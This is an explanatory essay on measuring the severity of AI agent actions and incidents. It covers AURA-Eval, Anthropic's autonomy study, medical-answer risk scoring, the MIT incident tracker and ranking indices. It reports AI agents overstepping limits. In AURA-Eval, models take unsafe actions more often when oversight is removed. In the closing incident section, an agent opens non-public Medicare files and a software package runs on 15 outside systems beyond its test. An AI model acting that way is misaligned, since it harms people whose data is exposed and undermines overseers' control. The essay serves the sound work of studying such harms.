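The cyberattack models of Murray and colleagues estimate losses over a year. An AI agent decides many times an hour whether to take its next action. It can delete a draft email, and some systems let it recall an unopened message, but it can't take back a message that a customer has read. Because the same agent can take a harmless action one minute and an irreversible one the next, a score for the agent as a whole, such as OWASP's, can't distinguish them.

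### Six factors in one email

*AURA-Eval* uses the example of an agent that sends an email without permission, and splits the severity of such an action into six factors:

| Factor | What it covers | Less serious | More serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm intensity | What the action itself does | The email contains a scheduling error | It contains passwords |
| Scale | How many people or systems it touches directly | One recipient | Every employee |
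| Target susceptibility | How sensitive or defenceless the target is | A colleague | A child |
| System dependency | How much else relies on the thing affected | A personal draft | A template the whole company uses |
| Oversight | Whether anyone can stop the action first | The agent must ask for confirmation | The email goes out without review |
| Reversibility | Whether anyone can undo it afterwards | The agent can recall the email | The contents are already public |

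Scale measures direct breadth, and system dependency adds indirect breadth. Harm intensity and target susceptibility affect depth. Oversight is closer to likelihood, because a confirmation prompt makes an email less likely to go out but no less harmful if it does.

*AURA-Eval* changes the factors one at a time, instead of combining them into a score, to see whether AI models adjust their behaviour. The researchers started with 157 recorded tasks in which an agent ran into a risk without anyone attacking it. In one, a user asks for a computer to shut down at midnight while a video editor is running. To raise target susceptibility, the researchers replaced the video editor with a monitor in an intensive care unit and kept the request the same. They cut each record off at a decision point and asked a model for its next thought and action. Three AI judges then voted on whether the action was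 safe.

Some scenarios offered a safe way to do what the user wanted and others didn't, so a model couldn't do well by refusing everything. The full test has 1,249 scenarios, and the researchers ran it on 20 models, including general-purpose open-weight models, which anyone can download.

| Models | Unsafe actions when a safe way exists | Unsafe actions when none exists |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models | 5–7% | 27–40% |
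| Other general open-weight models | 12–22% | 58–83% |

When there was no safe way to do the task, models acted unsafely in 60% of the scenarios with weaker oversight and 57% of those with larger scale, compared with 41% of those that changed target susceptibility and 38% of those that changed harm intensity. These averages come from different sets of tasks, because the researchers changed a factor only where the original task already involved it. A fairer comparison uses only cases where the model acted safely on the original task. Removing oversight led the model to act unsafely in 45 of 86 such cases (52%), while increasing the scale did so in 14 of 78 (18%).

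In one scenario, models at first withheld customers' personal data from an outside party, but sent the same data once the user had approved sharing in advance and become unavailable. Both versions would have received the same ratings for breadth, depth and reversibility, which is a good reason to record oversight separately.

To check the AI judges, three people independently labelled each of 84 actions as safe or unsafe. They agreed 89% of the time, or 0.76 after correcting for chance. A panel of five AI judges matched the human label for 79% of the actions, and for 97% of those on which all five judges agreed. The human agreement of 0.76 is much higher than the 0.09 for severity in *Farsight*, but the question was also easier because it had only two possible answers and concerned one specified risk.

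### A million real actions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at what agents do for paying customers. It sampled 998,481 tool calls, which are single steps such as running code or sending a message. Anthropic's model Claude rated each one from 1 to 10 for risk and again for autonomy. A risk of 1 means that nothing would follow if the action went wrong, and a 10 means that it could cause substantial harm. Anthropic then grouped similar actions and averaged their scores:

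| Group of actions | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Installing bug fixes on live websites | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |

Only 0.8% of the actions, or about 8,000 in the sample, appeared to be irreversible. Anthropic's example is sending an email to a customer. This percentage measures how often a mistake would be permanent but not how much it would matter, since an email with a typo is as irreversible as one that reveals a diagnosis.

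Anthropic gave Claude no fixed criteria for each level so that the model could take unforeseen circumstances into account. The company therefore treats the scores as "comparative indicators rather than precise measurements". It checked Claude's classifications against internal data where possible, but privacy limits prevented it from inspecting the customers' data. Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so the figure of 73% for actions with some human involvement is probably too high.

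The averages need even more caution than the individual scores. The trading group would average 2.2 if four fifths of its actions were rated 2 and the rest 3, but also if 13 of every 15 were rated 1 and the other two 10. A company would want to know which of these it had, and it could find out from the share of actions rated 8 or more, without doing arithmetic on ranks.

Rating each tool call separately can also miss harm that builds up over several steps. Copying a customer list to a temporary folder looks harmless, and so does sharing that folder with a contractor an hour later. Missing context can also make an action look riskier than it is. Anthropic believes that many of the riskiest actions in its sample were security tests, and it couldn't tell whether the cryptocurrency trades were real.

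### The worst error and the number of kinds

*Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* takes the highest of several ratings instead of adding them. Its AI judges check answers to patients for six kinds of risky language: treatment instructions, warnings against combining drugs, doses, advice on how urgently to seek care, mentions of especially dangerous drugs, and overconfident claims. They rate each kind from 0 to 5, where 2 means mild and reversible harm if the patient acts on the answer and 5 means a threat to life. The study also counts the kinds present and calls this count "risk breadth", but it does not measure the number of people affected.

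Suppose one answer suggests that severe chest pain could wait until morning and receives a 5 for urgency. Another recommends an antihistamine for a mild allergy, gives the usual dose and advises the patient to stay at home, and it receives a 2 on each of three dimensions.

| | Chest pain answer | Allergy answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 5 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Highest severity | 5 | 2 |
| Kinds of risky language | 1 | 3 |
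| Sum of ratings | 5 | 6 |
| Sum if levels 1 to 5 are renumbered 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 16 | 6 |

The sum ranks the allergy answer as worse, but renumbering the levels reverses the result. Comparing the highest severities ranks the chest pain answer as worse under any numbering that keeps the levels in order. This comparison still assumes that a 5 for urgency is as bad as a 5 for dosing, which the study's written examples for each level are meant to ensure. The count adds only a little information about accumulation, because an answer rated 5 and 5 gets the same summary as one rated 5 and 1.

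The study doesn't fully follow its own logic, because it averages severity across the three judges and then across 200 answers per model. The six models it tested all averaged between 1.24 and 1.43, which suggests they were about equally risky. In the separate categories, however, two of the three models with extra medical training mentioned dangerous drugs less than the general models they were paired with, but rated worse for overconfident claims.

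The AI judges also agreed least on overconfident claims and dangerous drugs. Their agreement on severity was 0.31 and 0.19 for these categories, compared with 0.71 for doses. The finding is more believable because the same pattern appeared in two pairs of models, but clinicians were still checking the method when the study came out.

### Thirteen kinds of harm

After an incident, a rater no longer has to estimate its likelihood but depends on what people reported. The MIT AI Incident Tracker covers 1,600 incidents from a public database, according to its *How is AI harming us?* A language model reads the reports and rates each incident for 13 kinds of harm, including physical, financial and psychological harm. The tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* has five levels for each kind, from Negligible to Catastrophic.

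The resulting profile has a separate rating for each kind of harm, rather than for breadth, depth and reversibility. It also can't capture harms that build up across many events, such as lost jobs. "Negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that kind, so an unnoticed harm gets the same rating as no harm.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker states that its language model agrees with a consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, and that an article will give the details. That agreement could be good or poor, depending on how closely the experts agree. The Tracker's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes how the team compared eight language models with the consensus. One of the team's two measures, quadratic weighted kappa, counts a gap of three levels nine times as much as a gap of one, so even this measure of agreement treats the steps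 between ordinal levels as equal.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports how well raters agreed on a simpler task, deciding whether an incident matches a given question. For injuries involving autonomous vehicles, agreement averaged 0.69 between a language model and people, and 0.56 between people. These averages come from only a few pairs of raters, and the task didn't involve judging severity.

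### An index built from ranks

*AI Harmonics* starts with a ranking of the groups that AI can harm, such as investors, workers and vulnerable people, by how severe the harm to them is. It then uses 816 annotations of incidents from another public repository to count how often experts linked each kind of harm to each group. The resulting index runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when more of the harm falls on the groups at the top of the ranking.

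To calculate it, the researchers draw a curve. The horizontal axis is the share of the harm that falls on a group and all those ranked below it, and the vertical axis is the group's rank divided by the number of groups. The area under the curve works out as:

Index = (average rank − 0.5) ÷ number of groups

The index therefore doesn't require exact severity scores, but it still spaces the ranks equally. Suppose there are three groups. Harm A falls entirely on the middle group, while 55% of harm B falls on the lowest and 45% on the highest.

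| | Harm A | Harm B | Worse harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank, groups numbered 1, 2, 3 | 2.0 | 1.9 | A |
| Index | 0.50 | 0.47 | A |
| Average if the groups are numbered 1, 2, 4 | 2.0 | 2.35 | B |

Changing the numbers assigned to the ranks can reverse the order of two harms unless one has at least as large a share of annotations as the other at or above every rank. *AI Harmonics* found the highest values for political and physical harms, and reports that its rankings stayed stable when the researchers reordered the groups or made the annotations less reliable. Those tests are useful, but they don't test the assumed spacing between ranks. The index also counts annotations, so an incident that harmed one worker can count as much as one that harmed thousands.

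Two of the same researchers and a colleague later applied the index to the MIT tracker's data in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*. They used the severity ratings of 1,498 incidents as of June 2026, when the data covered ten kinds of harm. They also calculated a second index, which measures how unevenly the incidents are spread across the severity levels. It includes direct harm, indirect harm and harm inferred from reports of the incidents.

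| Kind of harm | First index, direct harm only | Rank | Second index | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious content | 0.359 | 1 | 0.359 | 10 |
| Financial | 0.306 | 4 | 0.391 | 6 |
| Physical | 0.273 | 7 | 0.438 | 4 |
| Environmental | 0.250 | 10 | 0.461 | 1 |

The second index almost reverses the order of the first. Its maximum is 0.462, which it reaches when every incident has the same rating. Environmental harm comes first, very close to that maximum, because almost no incident involved any. The first index shows that their rating for it was Negligible, since 0.250 corresponds to an average rating of 1.

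*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* warns that a high value doesn't by itself mean greater severity, but also suggests the top categories may deserve closer examination when people set priorities. An official who saw only the second ranking could easily direct money toward addressing the kind of harm with the least evidence. A count of incidents at each severity level would prevent this mistake.

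### Two incidents with missing ratings

Two incidents that became public in 2026 show how much a rater may have to leave blank. In one, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In the other, which Anadolu Agency reported in July, a software package from Anthropic's model Mythos 5 ran on 15 outside systems.

| | Medicare portal | Software package |
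|---|---|---|
| Breadth: known | One portal | 15 systems |
| Breadth: still needed | How many people the files concerned, if any | How many people and organisations relied on the systems |
| Depth: known | The files were not public | The package ran without being confined to the test |
| Depth: still needed | Whether they held health or payment details, or only technical documents | Whether it exposed, changed or damaged anything |
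| Reversibility: still needed | Whether copies remain, and who has seen them | Whether the owners have removed it and recovered anything lost |

The 15 systems are the only useful count in the table, but that count doesn't determine the breadth. Fifteen test machines might matter only to the company that runs them, while 15 hospital servers could matter to thousands of patients. Reversibility is just as uncertain, because an owner can delete a package but can't undo the exposure of a medical record.

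If breadth and depth were each rated on a five-level scale and multiplied, the Medicare incident could score anywhere from 1, if the files were a few technical documents, to 20 or more, if they were the health records of over a million people. The score would then depend on the rule for missing answers. Canada's rule would put the incident near the bottom, while a worst-case rule like the one in CVSS 4.0 would put it near the top.

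*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), a review of more than 750 incidents, concludes that some uncertainty in incident reports is unavoidable. A database could therefore include an "unknown" rating, separate from "negligible". Editors could replace "unknown" when an investigation establishes what the files contained or what the package did.
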